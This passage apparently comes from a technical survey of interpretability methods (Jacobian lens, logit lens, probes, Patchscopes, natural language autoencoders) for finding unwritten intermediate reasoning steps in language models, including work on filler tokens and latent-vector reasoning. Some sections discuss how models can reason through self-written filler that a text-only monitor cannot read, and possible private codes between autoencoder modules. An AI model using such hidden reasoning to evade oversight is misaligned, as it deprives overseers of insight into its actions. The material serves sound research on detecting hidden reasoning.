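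The Jacobian lens also returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, puts the informative range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of its depth. Above that range, the lens mainly shows the next word. The lens can detect a value that forms at layer 20 of 80, such as Canada, only if that value persists into the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens can't read what is there.

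A variant called the R-lens changes how derivatives pass back through each layer. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), it can highlight different directions, especially in early layers, but it keeps the same vocabulary, so it doesn't solve the problem of names longer than one token.

The output is also only a list. It may include "Canada", "capital" and "Ottawa", but it doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

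An automatic detector's performance depends heavily on which words it counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a model would produce a marker tied to recognising a test. With Anthropic's set of words, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An extended set raised the median to 0.717 at the same position.

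### Replications, and a failure on GPT-2

The method has also worked on several other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, for a commentary that Anthropic invited. His team fitted the lens on only 25 prompts. A separate replication on four Qwen and Gemma models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reproduced five of the six main findings, most clearly on the largest model.

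An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 and 355 million parameters, had the opposite result. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next word, over 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer it did better by only one place, with median ranks of 220 and 221. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

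The Jacobian lens is not meant for predicting the next word, though. Gurnee and colleagues report that it is also the worst of the three lenses at this task on Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it is the best at finding intermediate steps. Its poor performance on GPT-2 is therefore what we would expect from their results.

In the same test, the Jacobian lens also did worse on words further ahead, by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural-log probability) on the small model and by 5 to 7 on the medium one. This is a bigger problem for the method because its definition includes effects on later positions. Two models are too few to establish whether the gap shrinks with model size.

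Neither measure tested whether the lens can find an unwritten step, and models of this size probably take few such steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The test is a good reason not to prefer the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, but it is only weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. On those models, the Jacobian lens did better in direct tests on intermediate steps.

The GPT-2 test also showed that comparing lenses by rank can be misleading. After the tester set all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's matrix entries to zero, the lens appeared to perform best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens score well on average whatever the state contains, so researchers need to read the lists of top tokens as well as the scores.

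### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, turn a hidden state into several short passages of text. An autoencoder of this kind has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives the hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original state. Training minimises the average squared error:

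Loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(h)

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and ordinary regression trains the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average state and 1 if it reproduces every state exactly.

The method needs no labels and no target, so it can find things that nobody thought to look for. But the loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The method depends on a warm start for readability, in which both modules first learn from summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a language model might attend to in each text. Without this step, some early runs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The warm start alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance,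 and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%.

The two modules could develop a private code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them on. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A fluent description can still be wrong. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Such errors can survive training because a false detail on the right theme still helps the reconstructor. Claims were more often correct when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy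 to use for checking individual claims.

These checks all test claims about the input text, which a reader can compare with the text. A reader can't use the text to check a claim that the model has worked out the country, and the error rate of such claims is unknown. For the Toronto sentence, a description might mention Canada only because the sentence is about a Canadian city.

Descriptions can also leave out the step that matters. Even a good autoencoder leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the word-like directions active in a state account for at most about 10% of the variance. A description could therefore reconstruct the state well and still omit a step such as Canada.

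The compute required limits where the method can be used. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 2,000-token text at one layer means generating about a million tokens. The method can also miss a concept if it is applied at the wrong layer. In one audit, a concept appeared in descriptions from an autoencoder just below the middle of the model but not in those from one two-thirds of the way up.

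### Matching the method to the target

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A list of values and labelled states for each layer | Listed values at any layer, even without a name | Everything outside the list |
| Logit lens | The model's weights | Single tokens, mostly in later layers | Most early content; unreliable on some models |
| Patchscopes | A second prompt and a layer for the insertion | Concepts of one or more words | The difference between stored and newly inferred content |
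| Jacobian lens | A one-time fit on 10 to 1,000 unlabelled texts | Single tokens that the model is disposed to produce now or later | Longer names, roughly the first third of the layers, relations between concepts |
| Template lens | A few hundred passages for each word | Listed words of any length | Unlisted words; may show the answer too early |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model for one layer | Unexpected content, in full phrases | Steps at other layers; adds false details |

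When the target is known, a linear probe at each candidate layer is the best choice. If the target is a single token, its Jacobian lens score is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the probe's training data. If the probe detects Canada but the lens doesn't, the model may store the country in a form that doesn't correspond to words, or the probe may have learned to predict it from the city's name.

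When the target is unknown, it makes sense to start with the Jacobian lens, which takes little enough compute to run at every position in the middle layers. An autoencoder can then describe the few positions where the lens's top-ranked tokens look odd. These descriptions are hypotheses, which a researcher can test by building a labelled set, training a probe, and running it on new prompts. The test is necessary because false alarms increase with both the number of sites searched and the number of words searched for. If a lens ranked a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at random, a watch list of 50 words would produce about 800 top-ten hits across 160,000 sites.

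In the early layers, a linear probe is the safest option, provided it beats a baseline that uses only the word embeddings. If either lens returns an empty list in these layers, that is not evidence that unwritten reasoning is absent.

A probe works for a concept that takes several words to express if labelled examples exist, and a template lens can cover a longer list of candidates. If nobody can list the candidates, the remaining options are Patchscopes and autoencoders, whose descriptions need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

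## Where intermediate steps have been found in ordinary prompts

Researchers have found intermediate steps at earlier tokens in some models and only at the final token in others. In one study, the answer to a four-hop question became readable before the first bridge entity did. The studies used models of very different sizes and prompts that give the facts in different orders, so no single result holds for every model. Together, the results suggest which positions and layers to check first.

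### Steps at an earlier token

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, ran an early large test on three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They read the hidden state at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, here "the singer of 'Superstition'". At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the state favoured the first token of the bridge's name:

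recall(l) = log P_lens("Stevie" | h(i, l))

Because the lens may favour some names whatever the prompt, the researchers compared each prompt with a near-copy that described someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should score higher with the "Superstition" prompt than with the "Thriller" one. By chance, this would happen half the time. At the best layer, it happened in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest. When the researchers changed the relation instead, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63%, 64% and 76%.

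The 71% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the model's last layer, where the state at an earlier token can't affect the answer. A high score there may only mean that the model expects the name to come next, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". The 63% comes from layer 20 of 32, where the state can still affect later tokens.

To test whether the models used the bridge, Yang and colleagues nudged the state in the direction that raised the recall score:

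h′ = h + α ∇recall(h)

The second test was whether a small nudge brought the model's prediction closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer it did so in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three models, again against 50% by chance. Larger models recalled the bridge more often without using it more often. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 0.71 × 0.64 = 45%, so there is no sign that the model used the bridge more on the prompts where it recalled it.

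The success rates behind these averages varied widely by type of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the recall test succeeded on up to 100% of prompts in the largest model, and the nudge test on 82%. A probe position that works well for one type of question may therefore work poorly for another.

Biran and colleagues studied when each hop happens in prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that models identify the bridge, John Lennon, in early layers and start on the second hop only afterwards. By then, the remaining layers may lack the fact that leads to Yoko Ono. Inserting states from later layers into earlier ones, which they call back-patching, could correct up to 66% of wrong answers. This suggests that a model can hold the right bridge and still give the wrong answer, so researchers who probe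 only correctly answered questions may miss some intermediate steps.

Cleaner evidence comes from a small model whose training data is fully known. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations. In its prompts, which run "entity, first relation, second relation", the logit lens gave the bridge a high probability at the first relation by layer 5. Above that layer, the probability of the answer rose at the second relation.

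To check that the layer-5 state represented the bridge, the researchers replaced it with the state from a different fact that led to the same entity. In our example, this would mean replacing the state from "Toronto, country" with the one from "Vancouver, country". During training, the model gave the right answer after this replacement increasingly often, in step with its accuracy on new questions. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. The state therefore came to carry something shared by different facts that lead to Canada, and the model used it.

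The format of the training data probably helps explain why the bridge formed so early in the text. A single fact in this data consists of an entity, a relation and a target, such as "Toronto, country, Canada". Because of the causal mask, the model's state after "Toronto, country" is the same whether the next token is "Canada" or a second relation. A model that has learned the single fact must therefore be able to predict "Canada" at that point in both cases. English prompts rarely require the bridge so early. In "The capital of the country where Toronto lies is", the word after "Toronto" is "lies", which the model can predict without identifying the country.

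The model formed the bridge correctly but failed on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own. According to the researchers, the lower layers already find the target for a single fact, so the upper layers need only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which they never learned to do for those facts. This fits Biran and colleagues' explanation of why models fail after finding the bridge.

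Much larger models also form unwritten values well before they use them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked it to complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed "fight", the word that would end it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model had chosen that word to suit the planned rhyme.

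In another of their prompts, the model had to choose A or B after learning whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens listed words such as "repeat" or "switch", depending on the outcome. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice. Line breaks and full stops are therefore worth probing, even though they have little meaning of their own.

### Steps at the final token

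Yao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model they trained from scratch with the smallest GPT-2 architecture. For four-hop questions, linear probes could consistently read all four entities in the chain, including the answer, only at the final token, which was a space after "Answer:".

They then used activation patching to find which layers mattered. For each hop, they chose a second question whose chain differed only in the entity at that hop, and copied the model's state at the final token of that question into the original run. The first entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth in higher layers. Patching earlier tokens had no effect. So the model forms its steps only at the final token, in the order of the hops.

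The model needed 20,000 questions to learn two-hop reasoning on this dataset, about 200,000 for three hops, and about two million for four. Training on shorter questions first reduced the four-hop requirement to about 100,000, because the model learned the early lookups in low layers and then added later ones above them. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be trained on two million questions in one fixed format, so we shouldn't expect its steps to be as orderly as this model's.

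*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports evidence from the final token in a pretrained model, Gemma 2 27B. The prompts were lists such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," where the right continuation is Beijing. No country appeared in the prompt, and the model had to infer from the examples that it should name the capital of each city's country. Its accuracy was high with 20 examples.

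The researchers patched individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions, at the final comma. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had a different task, such as giving the dialling code for a university's country. In one example, the outputs came from a prompt ending with a Swiss university and were inserted into a prompt asking for the capital of a British city's country. If the heads carry the country and not the answer, the model should now favour Bern, which is not the answer to either prompt. Patching one pair of heads in layer 24 moved the expected capital into the top ten in at least 73% of trials and to first place in more than 40%. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had only a weaker and noisier form of this mechanism.

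The paper describes these heads as resolving the bridge at the final token. But an attention head only adds up linear transformations of the states it attends to. If a head adds Switzerland to the final token, some state just below layer 24 probably already encoded Switzerland in a form a linear probe could read, possibly at the university's name. The experiment shows roughly the layer by which the country becomes available at the final token, but the model may have computed it at an earlier token.

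The best example of a longer chain in a frontier model is arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21 and then 42 to reach 49. At the final token, the Jacobian lens showed none of these three numbers in the first third of the model. 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way up, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers.

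The researchers confirmed these depths without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts in which it was some other value v, and added the difference to the state at one layer:

h′ = h + μ_v − μ_21

If the model uses the first sum at that layer, its answer should change to 2v + 7. The answer changed this way at around 71% of the model's depth, but not at earlier or later layers. The equivalent change to 42 worked at around 79%. A value can therefore affect the answer in only a narrow range of layers, which a probe at one fixed layer can easily miss. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so these depths are accurate only to within about four percentage points.

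They also examined the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced 21 with 63 in the hidden states, the most likely answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. The model evidently applies different operations to the two values. It also seems to have combined "times 2" into one operation, since replacing the word "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7.

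The first addition was harder to trace. Swapping 4 or 17 for another number had almost no effect, even though the lens clearly showed their sum. Part of the input to 21 came from the token "17", in a form the lens couldn't decode. The model may have done some of the addition at that token, before it read the rest of the expression. The values appear at the final token in the order 21, 42, 49, but the model may have started computing them at earlier tokens.

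### Swapping the bridge

Gurnee and colleagues also tested two-hop questions by exchanging one bridge for another. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The bridge is "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the Jacobian lens directions for "spider" and "ant". Multiplying the hidden state by the pseudoinverse of V gives two numbers, c = V⁺h, which measure how much of each direction the state contains. The researchers exchanged the two numbers, an operation written σ, and left the rest of the state alone:

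h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts, each with a randomly chosen replacement of the same type, the answer that matched the new bridge became the most likely one 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so Haiku's lower score could be chance.

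These percentages don't measure how often the models use a bridge. A swap can fail because the model answered without the bridge or because the lens direction captures the bridge imperfectly. The researchers made the swap at every token, so the result also doesn't show where in the prompt the bridge matters.

In a follow-up on 90 prompts, the researchers tested whether the result depended on using lens directions. They built a probe direction for each bridge from average hidden states, then split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, although it made up only about 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the lens part was held fixed. Most of what an ordinary probe detects may therefore have little effect on the answer.

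There is a simpler explanation for successful swaps that doesn't involve an intermediate step. Consider the prompt "The capital of the country where Lyon lies is". The directions for "France" and "Paris" might share a component, a general "Frenchness":

v_France ≈ Frenchness + country

v_Paris ≈ Frenchness + capital

The model could then go from Lyon to Frenchness, add the request for a capital, and reach Paris without identifying the country as France. Swapping France for Japan would still produce Tokyo, because it would also replace Frenchness with its Japanese equivalent.

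The main evidence against this explanation is the depth at which the swaps work. If the France swap works only through a component that Paris shares, exchanging Paris for Tokyo directly should work at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5 the bridge swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth (about 14 layers in an 80-layer model).

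This rules out only the simplest form of the objection. The comparison used only successful swaps, and because it reports a median, the model may still take the shortcut on some prompts. The lens direction for "France" may also capture Frenchness better in the middle layers than the direction for "Paris" does, in which case the bridge swap would work earlier even without a separate step.

In another of the paper's experiments, which used prompts that named France, exchanging it for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This doesn't help settle the question, because exchanging a shared Frenchness component would have the same effect. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence, because a component that 21 shares with 49 can't explain why replacing 21 with 63 gives 133, while replacing 42 with 63 gives 70. At least for that sum, the model seems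 to compute with separate intermediate values.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge

In the results so far, the bridge became readable before the answer, but *Layer-Order Inversion* reports cases in which the order was reversed. The researchers tested GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. For each model, they analysed the questions that the model answered correctly, along with every component fact. There were 408 such questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity was readable, both at the last token of the subject's name and at the last token of the question.

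For Llama 3's four-hop questions, the average earliest layers were:

| Entity | At the subject | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge | 5.61 | 19.43 |
| Second bridge | 5.59 | 13.18 |
| Third bridge | 4.06 | 6.08 |
| Answer | 4.64 | 4.24 |

The answer was readable at the last token by about layer 4.2, while the first bridge was not readable at the subject until about layer 5.6. At the last token, the four entities appeared in the reverse of their logical order. The result isn't explained by a few extreme cases, because among questions where both the answer and the first bridge were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

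However, the average result does not apply equally to all models. For GPT-J, the four-hop answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at layer 5.4. For Llama 3, the gap was only 1.4 layers. That gap fell to 0.8 or 0.2 layers, depending on the method, when the researchers discarded the 90% of Patchscopes outputs that least resembled the question. They did this because Patchscopes often produces noise in shallow layers, and a random output may happen to name the right country or city. Recording the earliest layer makes this problem worse, because a single chance match can make an answer appear readable too early.

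Patchscopes can also do some of the reasoning itself, so the original model may not have reached the answer by layer 4.

The researchers propose that models recall many related facts at once in the shallow layers, and that attention in deeper layers extracts the ones that fit the question. They call this probabilistic recall and extraction. Recall happens up the layers at each token and also across tokens, as more of the question becomes available. If π stands for a possible route to the answer and x for the question,

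P(answer | x) = Σ_π P(π | x) · P(answer | π, x).

One route goes through each bridge in turn, and another goes directly from the words of the question to the answer. The direct route can make the answer readable before the bridge is. On this view, the orderly sequences in other studies are only the most likely route, and a model may combine several routes to answer one question.

To test whether the early answer matters, the researchers added noise to the subject's embedding in one run, copied individual states from that run into a normal one, and measured how much each copied state reduced the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, states in the shallow layers of the last few tokens had more effect than those at the subject, and the difference grew with longer questions. In Llama 3, these last-token states had much less effect than those at the subject. The early answer therefore seems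 to have little influence on the output in Llama 3, even though it is clearest in that model, where the answer came before the bridge on average.

The recall-and-extract account also explains back-patching differently. A state from a deeper layer may strengthen the early recall of the answer, whereas Biran and colleagues thought it gave the model another chance at the second hop. Back-patching alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a deeper state can contain both the bridge and a partly formed answer.

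A search for the bridge should continue past the layer where the answer first appears. When Llama 3 is given four-hop questions, a probe at the last token might find the answer at layer 4 and the first bridge only at layer 19. That bridge may be a late copy of one that the model had already used at the subject's name.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Order of the prompt | Readout | Where the steps appeared |
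|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | LLaMA-2, 7B to 70B | Relations, then name | Logit lens | End of the phrase describing the bridge |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | 8 layers, trained from scratch | Name, then relations | Logit lens | First relation, by layer 5 |
| Yao and colleagues | Small GPT-2, trained from scratch | Relations, then name | Linear probes | Final token, in hop order |
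| *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* | Gemma 2 27B | Examples, then name | Patching of attention heads | Final token, at layer 24 |
| Gurnee and colleagues, arithmetic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Operations in sequence | Jacobian lens | Final token, from 71% of depth |
| *Layer-Order Inversion* | GPT-J and Llama 3 8B | Varied natural questions | Patchscopes | Subject and last token, with no fixed order |

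Word order explains part of the disagreement. When a prompt gives the entity before the relations, each hop becomes possible at a different position. Yao and colleagues' questions put the name last, so all four hops become possible at the same point, and nothing forces the model to take any hop before the others.

But word order can't explain why the bridge appeared only at the final token in Yao and colleagues' model. All the necessary information was available at the name, several tokens earlier. Yang and colleagues' prompts also put the name after the relations, yet the bridge was often readable at the end of the description.

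A likelier reason is the difference in training. Pretraining text mentions names in many contexts, and a model can't reliably predict from a name which fact about the person or place will be needed next. Recalling many facts as soon as a name appears is therefore useful. The Llama 3 results fit this, since the first bridge became readable at the subject by layer 5.6 on average, but at the last token only by layer 19.4. Yao and colleagues' model was trained on a narrow set of sentences and questions in fixed formats, where it needed the result of a chain only at the end, so looking facts up early was less useful.

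The number of hops seems to matter mainly when a model has had little practice with long chains. Yao and colleagues' model kept four hops in order after about two million training questions. Llama 3, which had no such specialised training, correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions but only 41% of four-hop questions when it knew every component fact. The layer-order analysis used only correct answers, so its four-hop sample may include unusually many questions for which the model had a direct association between the question and the answer. Early answers would then be more common in this sample than in four-hop questions generally.

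The readouts also cover different layers. Biran and colleagues found bridges in early layers, while the intermediate values in Opus 4.5 appeared only in the top third. This may be because arithmetic takes more layers than recalling a singer's name. But the Jacobian lens would miss a bridge in the first third of a model, which Patchscopes can cover. A direct comparison would need to test several readouts on the same model and put the name first in one version of each question and last in another.

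For a two-hop question in a pretrained model, a sensible place to probe first is the last token of the subject's name, or of the phrase that describes the bridge, in the lower and middle layers. The next is the final token, at every layer, including those above the layer where the answer first appears. Punctuation between these two positions is a reasonable third place. If the prompt contains filler tokens, the steps may be spread over those too. For some tasks, even a full search finds no separate step.

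## Filler tokens, loops and continuous thoughts

A model can do extra computation for unwritten steps if the prompt contains filler tokens, if the model runs the same layers more than once, or if it takes its own hidden states as input in place of words. In each case, the intermediate steps may move to sites that a probe designed for an ordinary prompt would not cover.

### What filler tokens add

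Ryan Greenblatt had shown that filler tokens help closed models such as Gemini 3 Pro chain facts. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the effect in two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt had a question, then filler such as a row of dots or numbers counting up from 1, then "Answer:", and the model had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy without filler and with a filler that helped.

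| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 3da − 79, where da depends on another variable | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

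Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations, so the two models' scores on that task aren't comparable.

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected with a causal mask. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones, by about 10 percentage points on one-fact addition. The gains levelled off and then shrank when the filler became very long. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cautions that the gain may not come entirely from extra computation, because inserting tokens also changes positions and attention patterns.

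A model can also write the filler itself. Given examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5, a later model trained for reasoning, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. Its accuracy on the equations was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots of its own and 46% when it counted to 25. A monitor that reads only the text would have only dots or numbers to check.

### The same chain with no filler, with dots and in writing

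Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 on 500 equation problems in each of three conditions. In one such problem, bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, and the model has to find 2cad − 29. The chain of values is 50, 100, 79, 158, 129.

| Between question and answer | Where the values are readable |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All at the answer position, in one pass, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones |
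| 25 dots | Spread across the dots, in the same order by depth |
| A written chain of thought | Each value just before the position where the model writes it |

With dots, the model seems to spread its ordinary single-pass computation over more positions rather than use each dot as a step in its working. We would expect this from the limit on serial depth, because a dot, unlike a written "79", doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer. But the comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the two computations use different algorithms.

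In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where the lens at layer 50 ranked it above all other numbers in 79% of correctly answered examples. The second number was easiest to read at one of the dots, at layer 51 (58%). The sum was easiest to read at the answer position, at layer 59, almost at the top of the model (88%). A search limited to the dots would have missed the best sites for the first number and the sum. The best sites were the same three with a Jacobian lens, and its accuracies were within two points.

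The readouts also help explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong, both numbers were usually still readable, but the sum was among the top two numbers in only 2% of cases, compared with 22% when the answer was right, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. On questions about capitals, the intermediate was less readable when the answer was wrong, so some of these failures probably happened at recall.

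### Transplanting the filler

At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, 15.8% of the attention from the answer position went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, this fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. This suggests that information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer, but attention weights alone don't show that the answer depends on this route.

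To test this, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as "Mozart's age at death plus 93" and "Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93". They then replaced the KV cache (the data a model saves for later tokens to attend to) at the filler positions of one run, the target, with data from the other, the donor.

With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, but it became the model's answer only 13% of the time. For the equations, the donor's answer similarly rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but it became the model's answer in only 6% of pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of pairs, mostly to some other number.

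The effect was probably partial because the transplant left the saved data at the question unchanged. The answer position could still draw on the original fact there and mix it with the donor's fact. So the experiment shows that the answer depends partly on the filler, and the filler could matter a lot even if the swap rate is low.

A narrower transplant tested whether the lens had identified the right positions. In two-fact addition with 50 dots, the lens could often read the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for the whole filler. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up by 12 places. For the second number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the full shift. The lens is therefore a good guide to which filler positions matter in this task. The transplant replaced every layer at once, so it doesn't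 show which layers matter.

### Decoding the filler without labels

The maps above require knowing which value to look for. Brauer and colleagues also developed a decoding procedure that needs no labels and no training:

1. Run the model on many questions of one type and save the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each state in the upper half of the model. From each token's probability, subtract its average across all the questions at the same layer and position. This removes words such as "filler" that score highly whatever the question.
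3. For each question, add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

If P_e(v | i, l) is the lens's probability for token v in example e, at position i and layer l, the total in the third step is

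S_e(v) = Σ_i Σ_l [ P_e(v | i, l) − mean_e′ P_e′(v | i, l) ].

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the intermediate value was among the top two guesses in 82% to 94% of correctly answered examples, depending on the task and model. For two-fact addition, the top two guesses had to include both numbers. Without a judge, the values were among the top two decoded tokens 35% to 85% of the time.

The first control replaced each list with one from another example of the same task. Success fell to about 1%, so the judge wasn't just guessing values that are common in the task. Further controls on two-fact addition tested what the judge contributed. On DeepSeek V3, the judge found both correct numbers 82% of the time with the full list, but 36% when the list contained only numbers, almost the same as with no judge. When the researchers kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random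 ones, the judge recovered both correct numbers 39% of the time.

The 39% suggests that the judge sometimes worked out the numbers itself, presumably by looking up the atomic numbers of elements named in the list, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it selects from values already there. Finding 74 at a dot shows that the model recalled tungsten's atomic number, but "tungsten" is in the question, so finding that word shows only that the question reached the dot. The figures without a judge are therefore safer for this task. Both numbers were in the top two in 35% of DeepSeek V3's examples and in the top ten in 77%. For Kimi K2, both were in the top two in 74% of examples.

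The equations are a cleaner test because their nonsense variable names give the judge no clues. On this test, the middle value of the chain (79 in the example) was in the top two 82% of the time, with or without a judge. The product before it (100) was in the top two only 11% of the time, so the procedure may recover one step of a chain and miss an adjacent one.

All these tasks divide cleanly into known steps with short names. The procedure also depends on having many questions in the same format, with the filler at the same positions. The judge's instructions specified whether to look for one number, two numbers or a concept. An auditor with a single suspicious transcript would have none of this help. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to tasks of this kind and to models that aren't trying to hide their reasoning. A goal or an intention to deceive, for example, may not correspond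 to any single token.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models have a dedicated place for unwritten reasoning, between the question and the answer. A special token starts the reasoning, the model processes a fixed number of vectors that it produced itself, and another token ends the reasoning. The model then answers in words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes this routine for the two best-known designs, Coconut and CODI. In Coconut, the final hidden state at one position replaces the usual word embedding as the input at the next. Unlike a filler token such as a dot, this vector can carry a result back to the bottom layer, so the steps can build on one another as they do in a written chain of thought.

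CODI learns from written reasoning by having the same model also act as a teacher that writes out its steps during training. The training pulls the hidden state before the silent answer towards the teacher's hidden state. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the hope that the vectors will take on the step-by-step structure of the text.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether they do. They trained small CODI models, with three layers and six thought vectors, to update a running value s with each new input x:

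s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the value starts at 6. It then becomes 55, which leaves 5, the bridge, and then 21, the answer.

In these two-hop problems, the logit lens could read the bridge at all six thought positions. A linear probe could read it even earlier, after layer 2 at the marker that begins the thought. Probes couldn't read the last input at any thought position, because attention carried it straight from the prompt to the marker just before the answer, and the model combined it with the bridge only there.

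Activation patching showed that the positions where the bridge was readable differed in how much they affected accuracy. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, which spoiled the bridge, and then restored the correct hidden state at one position. Restoring it at the beginning marker recovered full accuracy. Restoring it at the first thought recovered about 80%, and at the second about 70%. Restoring it at later thoughts recovered nothing.

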